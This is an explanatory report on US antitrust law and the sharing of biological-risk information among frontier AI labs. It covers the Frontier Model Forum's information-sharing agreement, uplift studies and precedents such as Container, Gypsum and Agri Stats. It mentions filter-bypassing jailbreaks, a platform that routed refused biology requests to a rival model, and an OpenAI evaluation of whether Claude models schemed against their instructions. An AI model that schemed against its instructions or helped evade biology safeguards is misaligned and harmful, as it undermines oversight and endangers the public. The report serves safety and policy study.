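# Antitrust law and the sharing of biological-risk information between rival AI developers

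## Why does antitrust law matter when rival AI labs warn each other about biological risk?

Antitrust law, called competition law in most of the world, restricts cooperation between companies that should be competing. Its classic target is price-fixing cartels, but it also covers less serious dealings between competitors, including some exchanges of information. The labs that develop frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are competitors because they sell similar products to the same customers. They also face a common danger, that someone will use one of their models to help make a biological weapon. A lab that learns something new about that danger may well want to tell the others, but US antitrust law has no general exception for competitors who talk about safety.

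Suppose testers at one lab find a way to defeat the filter that keeps its model from giving dangerous biological help. Other labs build similar filters, so the testers suspect those have the same flaw. They draft a message to their counterparts at three rivals, describing the flaw, giving the date they expect to have a fix, and asking whether everyone would hold back their next model until they have checked their filters. The lab's lawyers have little objection to the description of the flaw, but they dislike the date and strike out the question about the next model. They then ask the testers to send nothing until someone has considered the message carefully, and in the meantime the flaw may stay open at all four companies.

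That case is invented, but labs do come across things their rivals need to know. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation that began in May of that year, when the company's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from countries where the company offers no service. The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected labs and with government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic's filter had worked, but it achieved little by itself. The competitor had no obvious way of knowing that Claude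 would have refused some of the requests it received.

### Biological uplift

Biological uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause biological harm, compared with the other tools that person could use. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, an issue brief from an industry body to which several labs belong, distinguishes two ways in which AI could add to the danger. AI may lower the barriers to entry, so that more people could attempt something harmful, or raise the ceiling of harm, so that people who already have the skills could do something worse.

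Most of the measurements concern the barriers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had access to several leading models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Some problems allowed up to 13 hours of work. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without models on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Despite the labs' safeguards, which are meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information with both beneficial and harmful uses. The study had only 57 participants, and all of the work was done on a computer.

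*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and found no significant difference between those with models and those without. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% of those without. It is doubtful how much this should reassure anyone now, because *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. However, the reanalysis measured the quality of the advice, not what novices would manage to do with it.

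The models have improved since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge. The model also refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three models in that family as "High" in biological and chemical risk under the company's own safety framework. Evaluators have since moved on to harder questions. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.

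The gap between 66% and 90% may matter most for antitrust. If labs' models differ that much in what they refuse, a determined user will look for the most permissive one, so a lab with better safeguards has a reason to help its rivals improve theirs.

### Why a lab cannot simply publish what it finds

Researchers normally publish their discoveries, and publication raises few antitrust concerns because it reaches everyone at once. But publishing a weakness in a filter against biological misuse can cause the harm that the discovery should help prevent. A useful warning has to include enough detail for an engineer at another lab to reproduce the failure, and an attacker could use the same detail to reproduce it too. A vague announcement would be of little use to the engineer and might still encourage attackers to look for the weakness.

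The established practice in software is for whoever finds a flaw to tell the maker privately and publish after the maker has fixed it. When several AI labs' filters share a flaw, however, a lab that finds it would be reporting it to its competitors. Some models also cannot be fixed, because once a lab has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it has no way to recall the copies.

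Test results pose a milder version of the problem. Testers can publish a refusal rate, as SecureBio did, but publishing a list of the prompts the model failed to refuse would be riskier.

Anthropic took roughly this approach in its 2026 cases. It did not publicly identify the biological agents, research techniques, institutions or countries involved. One reason it gave was to protect the scientists, since it did not claim that they meant harm. It sent its findings on the May case directly to the affected labs, presumably in a more usable form.

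Dangerous projects can also be hard to recognize, because much dangerous biology looks like ordinary biology, and the same experiment may serve a vaccine or a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Often a project looks worrying only in context, and one lab may see only part of that context. The novices whom Zhang and colleagues studied could move freely between several companies' models. Someone who spread a harmful project across models in the same way could leave each lab with a fragment that looks harmless.

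A lab can take such findings to a government body, as Anthropic did. But the engineers who can repair a rival's filter work for the rival, so the natural channel is private communication between competitors, which draws the attention of antitrust lawyers.

### What counts as an agreement

Two federal statutes matter most. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, because any contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw much of ordinary business. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition". It covers everything section 1 does and somewhat more, but only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it.

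Section 1 applies only when at least two parties have made an agreement. A lab that decides alone to tighten its filter, drop a customer or shelve a model has made no agreement, so it cannot violate Section 1. The threshold for an agreement is low. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the fullest treatment of the subject so far, quotes a Justice Department manual under which an "understanding or meeting of the minds" is enough. In a criminal case the agreement itself is the offense, even if nobody acts on it. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstances, such as a series of messages followed by matching actions.

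Similar conduct by rivals is not enough on its own to support a claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). This gives labs a good deal of room to adopt similar safeguards. Anthropic concluded from its misuse cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users, and it welcomed similar steps by other labs. The similarity raises no problem under section 1 if each lab made the decision independently, but it might if they agreed on it during a call.

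The invented warning looks fairly safe by this test. Each lab that receives it has its own reasons to fix its filter, so they could all do so without an agreement. But an arrangement to swap such warnings regularly is itself an agreement, and the question becomes whether it restrains trade. The line the lawyers struck out was riskier than it looked. The FTC has used section 5 against companies that merely invited a rival to collude, so a proposal that everyone hold back a model could create legal trouble even if no one replied.

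### The per se rule, the rule of reason and ancillary restraints

Once there is an agreement, nearly everything depends on which of two tests a court applies.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements between competitors without examining their effects in the particular case, because agreements of that kind are so reliably harmful. The rule covers price-fixing, the division of markets, and output restrictions, which are agreements to make, improve or sell less than the parties otherwise would. It also covers some group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with a particular customer, supplier or rival. A plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed and, when suing for damages, that it caused a loss. The defendants may not argue that their motives were good or that the result was beneficial.

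Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which looks at actual effects. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market, for example through higher prices, lower output or worse quality.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants show that the agreement also had a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
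3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have had the same benefit with less harm to competition.

If the case is still undecided after that, courts weigh the harm against the benefit. Few get so far, because most plaintiffs fail at the first step. This is why the choice of test comes close to deciding the outcome. (Between the two there is also a "quick look", for arrangements whose harm would be plain to anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics.)

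When a court weighs a safety agreement under antitrust law, it weighs the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. A lab would instinctively point to the attack the agreement might prevent, but fewer deaths are not, on the face of it, a benefit to competition. The lab would have to make its safety argument in market terms, perhaps by showing that customers value a model they can trust.

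Even an apparent output restriction sometimes escapes the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on the number of televised college football games, reasoning that a sports league cannot exist unless the competitors agree on some things. The Court still found the limit unlawful. Felstead notes that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with the type of arrangement, and no court has much experience with safety agreements between AI labs.

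The doctrine of ancillary restraints offers more dependable protection. Courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that would be illegal on its own if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to make that project work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers planned neighboring stores on one site, and each promised not to sell the other's main lines there. Without the project, the promise would have been a plain division of the market. A federal appeals court treated it as ancillary because neither retailer would have wanted to build beside a store that could take the customers it drew in.

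The ancillary restraints doctrine might apply to many joint projects between AI firms. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) mentions research consortia, shared computing power and safety initiatives. If two labs write a common test of biological uplift, a promise by each not to train its models on the test questions is plainly ancillary, since the test would be worthless otherwise. A promise that neither will release a model until both have passed is much harder to defend as ancillary, because the test works without it.

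### Who can sue, and for what

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC (together, "the agencies") both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the DOJ can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' laws. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most US antitrust cases.

A company convicted of a criminal antitrust offense faces a fine of up to $100 million, which a court can raise to twice the gain or loss from the offense. An individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. In practice, the DOJ mostly reserves prosecution for price-fixing, bid-rigging and market division, so an engineer who describes a broken filter to a colleague at another lab is in no realistic danger of jail. The agencies' usual civil remedy is an injunction or order that stops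 the conduct.

A company's lawyers probably worry more about private damages. A plaintiff who wins collects three times the actual loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the entire sum, and under federal law a defendant who pays it cannot make the others contribute. The agencies' sympathy does not help much, because a private plaintiff can sue without their consent.

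A private plaintiff must show a loss caused by reduced competition. It is hard to think of anyone who could show this if one lab only warned another about a filter. A biotech company that lost access to every leading model in the same week might be able to, as might a business that paid more because a better model came out late.

The risk in the hypothetical case is low, but a cautious lawyer cannot call it zero. The agencies have issued no guidance specific to safety cooperation between AI labs, although they are revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has argued to the agencies that legal uncertainty does harm mainly by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon projects. That is plausible but very hard to check, because abandoned projects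 leave little evidence.

### Three kinds of joint conduct

Felstead lists seven ways labs could cooperate. Two of them, sharing computing power and building models jointly, are familiar types of joint venture. The other five can be ranked fairly well by how much freedom the labs give up, and the more they give up, the greater the legal risk.

**Exchanging information**, such as incident reports, test methods, and warnings like the one in the invented case, leaves every lab free to act as it likes. The antitrust risk depends on what else the message contains. Competitively sensitive information means non-public facts, such as prices, costs, capacity or release dates, that would help rivals coordinate or stop competing. A lab can describe a flaw without revealing any of these facts, but the date of the fix might be sensitive if customers are waiting for the product that includes it.

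**Adopting common safeguards or refusals** takes away some of that freedom. If labs agree that their models will all decline certain biological questions, they stop competing on that feature of their products. A shared technical standard for testing is a mild form of this, while an agreement to turn away the same customers starts to resemble a group boycott. The biotech company from the last example could be a legitimate business that the labs misjudged.

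**Jointly delaying or withholding models** reduces competition the most, since labs compete largely on the timing and quality of new models. An agreement to pause fits the ordinary description of an output restriction, and so fits the per se rule. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, calls it a hard case because a coordinated pause may also be the most practical and useful safety measure on the list.

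Safety warnings and commercial information are easier to separate in theory than in conversation. An engineer who hears about a serious flaw will want to know how long the fix will take, and the answer may reveal a release date. The natural next question is whether both labs should wait.

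## What do rival labs already share about biological risk?

Since March 2025, six of the largest AI developers have had a written agreement to exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Some labs also deal with one another directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

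### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations. According to its *Our mission*, it does not lobby, its members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it. It is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Its legal form does not protect it from antitrust law, because an agreement that competitors make through a trade association is still an agreement between competitors.

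The Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, disclose how it evaluates and reduces their risks, and commit to three years of financial support. It must also have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment. Each member runs its own reviews and decides alone whether to hold a model back, so this condition does not commit members to a joint pause.

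The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company somewhat behind the leaders could qualify. The Forum still had the same six members in June, when its executive director testified at a congressional hearing (Meserole, 2026). All six are American, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, nor is any Chinese or European developer. Their absence is a weakness in handling biological risk, because they do not receive the members' warnings.

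### The information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum first tried briefings based on the members' own publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and OpenAI's reports on misuse. All the members then signed the agreement, which allows them to share information but does not require them to.

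It covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about who may be behind an attempt and how it works.
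- **Capabilities of concern** are things frontier models can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A broken biological filter clearly belongs in the first category. It is harder to place a customer who pays for an ordinary account, uses no jailbreak and works patiently on something dangerous. The definition of a threat covers attacks on models, and this customer would be using a model to carry out an attack. The Forum lists "potential threat actors" among its examples, though, so members may read the category more broadly. This matters because a harmful project spread across several labs could look just like this customer's work.

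Only member companies can receive the information, and they can use it only for certain purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, evaluating models and preparing for incidents. The one closest to product development is creating artificial training data to fix a known safety gap. Setting prices and planning releases are not on the list.

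These limits have roughly the same effect as the lawyers' changes to the testers' message in the invented case. The description of the flaw could go to the other members, but the date of the fix and the question about holding back the next model fit none of the three categories.

It is difficult to judge how well the limits work in practice. The Forum has stated several times that its arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but it does not appear to have published the agreement itself. Its summaries omit who inside a company may read a shared report, whether a lawyer checks it first, and whether the sender can exclude a particular rival. An antitrust lawyer would want to know these details, because an engineer who works on both safeguards and product launches cannot easily forget what a competitor has disclosed.

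The Forum first reported results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on biological and cyber requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends, including documents on emerging practice for how models answer such requests and datasets for testing the answers.

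The update gives no figures for how many reports members sent, how many concerned biology, or how many companies contributed. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete" improvements at its members, but it described none. The channel evidently works to some degree, but on this evidence an outsider could not tell whether it carries many messages a year or just a few.

In the February update, the Frontier Model Forum also planned a trial of sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on that expansion. The Forum keeps its channel separate from any legal duty to report incidents to a government. Its slides for a workshop in May, which have the same title as its brief from that month, state that it has no part in mandatory reporting. The brief argues that companies will share less if sharing might trigger such a duty, and that legal ambiguity and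 fear of legal liability also discourage sharing. This is plausible, though the Forum's members would benefit from more legal protection.

### The biology workstream

Much of the Forum's work on biology concerns methods. Its AI-Bio workstream has held regular meetings of members' staff and outside biosafety experts to discuss how misuse might happen, how to test for it and which safeguards to use. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three papers that drew on these meetings. One classifies biological safety tests, and another proposes sorting their results into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept within the company.

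The remaining paper, from May 2025, discusses the threshold at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum presented this threshold as an emerging industry consensus. Antitrust lawyers tend to read that phrase carefully, because companies that agree on when a model is dangerous can end up jointly deciding to restrict it. A published threshold that each company applies for itself is much easier to defend than a private understanding about what happens when a model crosses it.

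The Frontier Model Forum withholds a good deal of information about biological risk. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, it publishes in this area only after experts have reviewed the material for hazards. The material it does publish is fairly general. For its July 2026 brief on AI agents and biological tools, it consulted experts at its member companies but reported no test results from their models.

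The Forum is similarly cautious with the tests themselves. The AI Safety Fund, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors support, has paid for two sets of biological test questions, both described in the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions and is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The other set, from Nemesys Insights, has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Forum described it as complete in June 2025, but its annual report still listed the data as forthcoming, pending a review of whether release would be hazardous. Common tests like these let labs measure the same abilities without showing one another their private test questions.

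### The wet-lab study

The Forum also helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience carry out the practical steps involved in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Novices with access to the models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without access. All the materials were harmless or low-risk. The other funders were Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, and the Packard Foundation.

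Most participants were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They ran without their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, so the classifiers cannot explain the result.

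The middle three tasks were the core ones, and only nine people completed all three. Other results showed some signs that models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with access to models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

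The trial was too small to reliably detect whether models helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the observed rates were far lower. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The headline result is therefore weak evidence that mid-2025 models were no help.

The companies provided help as well as money. Hong and colleagues thank staff from all six Forum members for helping with design and operations, although the funders had no authority over either. The Forum had promised that an independent board of experts would review the results before publication. However, the board that authorized publication included one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio, so it was not fully independent of the funders.

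For antitrust purposes, though, the trial is among the safest kinds of joint work. It compared people who had models with people who did not, so it did not rank the companies' products, and its results are public.

### Direct dealings between labs

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. The tests covered only publicly available models, and both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface in four areas, none of which was biology: whether they put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, how well they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made things up, and whether they schemed against their instructions.

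Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models included requests about bioweapons. VentureBeat reported that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. The tests measured whether a model would go along with a harmful request, but not biological uplift, since a model may agree to help and then give useless advice.

The commercial risk was low as well. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so its published scores described older models. OpenAI also warned that differences in access and familiarity ruled out exact comparisons between the two companies' systems.

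OpenAI has disclosed much less about its more recent contacts. On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, the company's global policy chief, said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for rivals helping one another on safety. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had commented when the report appeared.

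Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, as Yildirim reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). The two companies seem to disagree about the law, but one may have been thinking of comparing safeguards and the other of slowing development together.

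Lehane's reported remarks leave open whether the talks covered biology, whether the companies exchanged documents, and whether the Forum was involved. Soon afterwards, subscribers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit gives all four a reason to say little. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reported plans by the same three labs for their own standards body, modeled on FINRA, the organization through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. It is unclear whether the plan came out of the talks.

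### What passes between the companies

Sorted by what the companies exchange, the known activities fall into three groups, and a fourth is possible.

| What the companies exchange | Known examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The Forum's biology papers, common tests, help with the design of the wet-lab study | Members and outside experts; often the public |
| Results on released models | The OpenAI and Anthropic tests | The two companies, then the public |
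| Live threats | Jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities shared under the Forum's agreement | Forum members only |
| Facts about unreleased models | None confirmed | Unknown |

The last row shows the most important gap in the public record. The Forum's definition of a capability of concern does not distinguish between models on sale and models still in training, so members could in principle use the agreement to warn one another about either. The Forum has not disclosed whether they do.

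Such a warning would be most useful before the model is released. Suppose a lab finds that a new training method has sharply increased its next model's ability to plan laboratory work. Rivals trying similar methods would want to know while they still have time to test their own models and strengthen their safeguards. But they would also learn from the warning how capable a competitor's next product is likely to be, and perhaps roughly when to expect it.

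## When does exchanging information itself break antitrust law?

A lab that warns its rivals about an unreleased model could break antitrust law even if nobody agrees to delay or withhold anything. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an exchange of information between competitors can be evidence of a hidden agreement, usually one to fix prices, or it can be illegal as a harmful practice in its own right.

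A plaintiff who alleges a hidden agreement often has no document proving it, only evidence that the companies acted alike after talking to each other. If a court infers from this evidence that they agreed to fix prices, the per se rule applies.

A plaintiff who challenges the exchange itself must prove that the companies agreed to swap information, which is easier than proving that they agreed to fix prices. But the court then applies the rule of reason, so the plaintiff must also show that the swap harmed competition. In *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), Judge Sotomayor called the two claims closely related but "analytically distinct", and the Justice Department has described the law in much the same way.

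Suppose four labs hold a call about a broken filter, and within two weeks all four delay their next models. A customer might argue that the labs agreed on the delay during the call. The customer might also argue, in the same lawsuit, that even without an agreement, each lab heard the others' release dates and stopped hurrying.

The antitrust agencies have rarely sued over an information exchange alone, according to a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Most of the law therefore comes from a few cases about ordinary products and salaries.

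### Boxes, wallboard and salaries

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court considered 18 companies that together shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the southeastern United States. The companies never agreed on what to charge, but when one wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked. The rival usually answered, expecting the same favor in return. These exchanges were irregular, and often a company could have found the price in its own records or asked the customer.

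The Court held that this habit of answering was itself an illegal agreement. A company that knew a rival's price usually matched it, when it might otherwise have gone lower to secure the order. Prices were falling and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years, which is unusual for a successful cartel, but the majority found it sufficient that the exchange had limited price competition. Three justices dissented because they thought the government had not proved any such effect in a market so easy to enter.

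*Container* left it unclear whether the per se rule covered exchanges of prices. Justice Fortas joined the majority but wrote separately that he did not read the decision as making such exchanges per se illegal. He relied on evidence of actual effects, including sharp price cuts in some periods when companies stopped exchanging prices. The Court confirmed in 1975 that exchanging price information is not a per se violation.

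The labs would most naturally defend an exchange by saying that it serves a good purpose, and the Court considered a similar defense in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978). The eight largest makers of gypsum wallboard had about 94% of national sales. The government prosecuted six manufacturers and some of their executives, largely because the companies telephoned one another to check the price a rival was offering a specific customer. The defendants said they were trying to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts charging different customers different prices but lets a seller match a competitor's low offer. They said they had to find out whether such offers were real, and that they were also guarding against fraud by customers.

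An appeals court accepted that calls between rivals made solely to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act could not violate the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that such calls still needed "close scrutiny". The Robinson-Patman defense required only a good-faith belief that a rival's offer was real, so a seller did not need the rival to confirm it. A lab should expect similar treatment if it says it exchanged information to prevent a biological attack. Its purpose may help explain the exchange, but a judge can still ask whether the engineers needed to send everything they did.

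*Gypsum* is also partly reassuring for those engineers. The Court held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent, which a jury may not presume from an effect on prices alone, and it upheld the reversal of the convictions. In a footnote, it added that exchanging information can make markets more competitive, and that courts should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

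*Todd* shows how a court does this. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that employed 80–90% of the industry's workforce. She alleged that they kept salaries down by exchanging detailed pay data through a consulting firm, and that their staff met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. A lower court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it. At that stage the appeals judges had to assume the allegations were true, so they did not decide whether anyone was liable.

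The oil companies argued that their jobs were too varied for anyone to coordinate pay, and Sotomayor agreed that varied products normally make coordination harder. But the companies had made their jobs comparable by matching them to a set of benchmark jobs at Chevron and agreeing on percentage adjustments for imperfect matches.

AI models are varied products too, and a common test of biological uplift puts them on one scale. If labs regularly swap their scores in private, scores from a common test reveal more than scores from tests each lab designed for itself. This is no reason to avoid common tests, which have obvious safety value.

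Using a consulting firm did not protect the exchange from antitrust challenge either. The firm combined the salary figures before distributing them, but a company could obtain figures drawn from as few as three competitors. The companies could also discuss their own budgets directly at the meetings.

### The Agri Stats case

*United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of how the government thinks about information exchange. The Federal Register notice contains the Justice Department's complaint, a proposed settlement and an explanation of both. Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected data directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors, audited it and sent it back as detailed reports. A processor could learn how its price for a particular cut of chicken compared with the national average, and how much more it would earn by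 charging that average. Most reports covered individual companies or facilities, and some were only a week old. Agri Stats refused to sell them to grocers, restaurants, farmers or workers.

The department sued in 2023, and six states joined it. It alleged that the exchange itself violated section 1, so it did not have to prove that the processors had agreed on prices. Its economic expert estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7%, and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after processors in those markets stopped participating. The expert also found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price marked low by Agri Stats as to cut one marked high. These estimates come from one side of the lawsuit and were never tested at trial.

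The parties settled in May 2026, shortly before the trial was due to begin. The judge had refused in April to rule for Agri Stats without a trial, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). The settlement is therefore better evidence of what the government objects to than of what a court would find illegal.

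According to the department, companies that can see one another's choices compete less even if they never collude. A company that expects rivals to notice and match a price cut has less reason to make it. Shared data may also make it easier for companies to start colluding, and those already colluding can use it to catch any that break the agreement.

The department also warned that sharing can discourage innovation, because a company gains less from a better method if rivals can copy it quickly. This argument could apply to safeguards. A lab that has built an excellent biological filter may be able to advertise it as a reason to choose its model, and it would lose that advantage if it had to share the design with everyone. The concern seems weak when a lab chooses to warn others about a flaw, but it would be more serious if labs had to share every improvement. Agri Stats had a "give-to-get"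 policy that required processors to submit complete data for all their facilities, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members decide what to share.

The proposed settlement would last up to ten years, and Agri Stats had to follow its terms while it awaited court approval. Agri Stats may no longer give processors its sales reports or non-public prices. Most other figures must be averages or totals that combine data from several companies. In reports that cover at least half of a market, each combined figure must draw on at least three processors, none of which supplies more than 70% of the data. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if it reveals decisions about production. Most reports must be on sale to anyone in the United States.

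The settlement's exceptions let Agri Stats continue to share anonymous data from individual companies about what they feed their animals, if each company decides for itself whether to take part. Agri Stats may also keep some technical measurements among the companies that contribute them, including animal mortality and the temperature of the tanks used in processing. The department said the evidence did not show that the information exempted from public sale could harm competition. These exceptions resemble a safety exchange between AI labs because competitors privately share facts about how well a process works. But they are part of a settlement with one company and would not bind a court in a case about AI.

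Private lawsuits led Agri Stats to pause its pork and turkey reports in 2019, four years before the Justice Department sued. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that consumers asked a court in August 2026 for final approval of a separate settlement, after about ten years of litigation. A lab could therefore face private lawsuits even if the agencies raise no objection.

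### How the factors apply to labs

**Market concentration** counts against the labs. Courts worry most about exchanges in markets with few sellers, because a handful of companies can follow one another's moves. The 18 box makers in *Container* and the 14 oil companies in *Todd* were few enough to concern the courts, and the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. The labs could argue that they also compete with open-weight models and smaller developers, but they would be unwise to count on winning that argument.

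The type of information matters more. Prices, costs, output and future plans help a company predict what its rivals will do in the market, whereas a description of how a filter fails mostly helps a company repair its own.

Courts also consider the age and detail of the information. They prefer old data to current data, and they are especially suspicious of information about the future. They prefer industry averages to figures that identify a company or customer. The Justice Department also considers reliability, because companies can coordinate more easily when they trust the numbers.

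Finally, they ask **who can see the information**. Public information can help buyers compare products and bargain, but information shared only among sellers gives them an advantage. Frequent private meetings raise more concern, particularly if participants discuss how they will use what they have learned.

These factors are poorly suited to safety warnings. A good warning is current, specific, reliable and secret, all of which would count against an exchange of prices. A warning about a flaw in a lab's filter would be useless if the lab held it for 45 days and then averaged it with information from two competitors, and attackers could use the flaw if the lab published it.

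The age, detail and secrecy of shared information probably matter mainly because they affect what companies can do with commercial information. Keeping a filter flaw secret does not help labs charge customers more. A court that followed this reasoning would give most weight to the type of information, as the agencies did in their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity threat information. The reasoning seems sound, but no court has applied it to AI safety.

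### The old health-care safety zones

Companies once had some numbers to work with. In statements from the 1990s, the agencies described "safety zones" for health-care providers, a type of safe harbor, meaning conduct that enforcers say they will not challenge. Hospitals and other providers could take part in a survey of prices or wages under these conditions:

- A third party, such as a trade association, consultant or university, ran the survey.
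- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- Nobody who received the results could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

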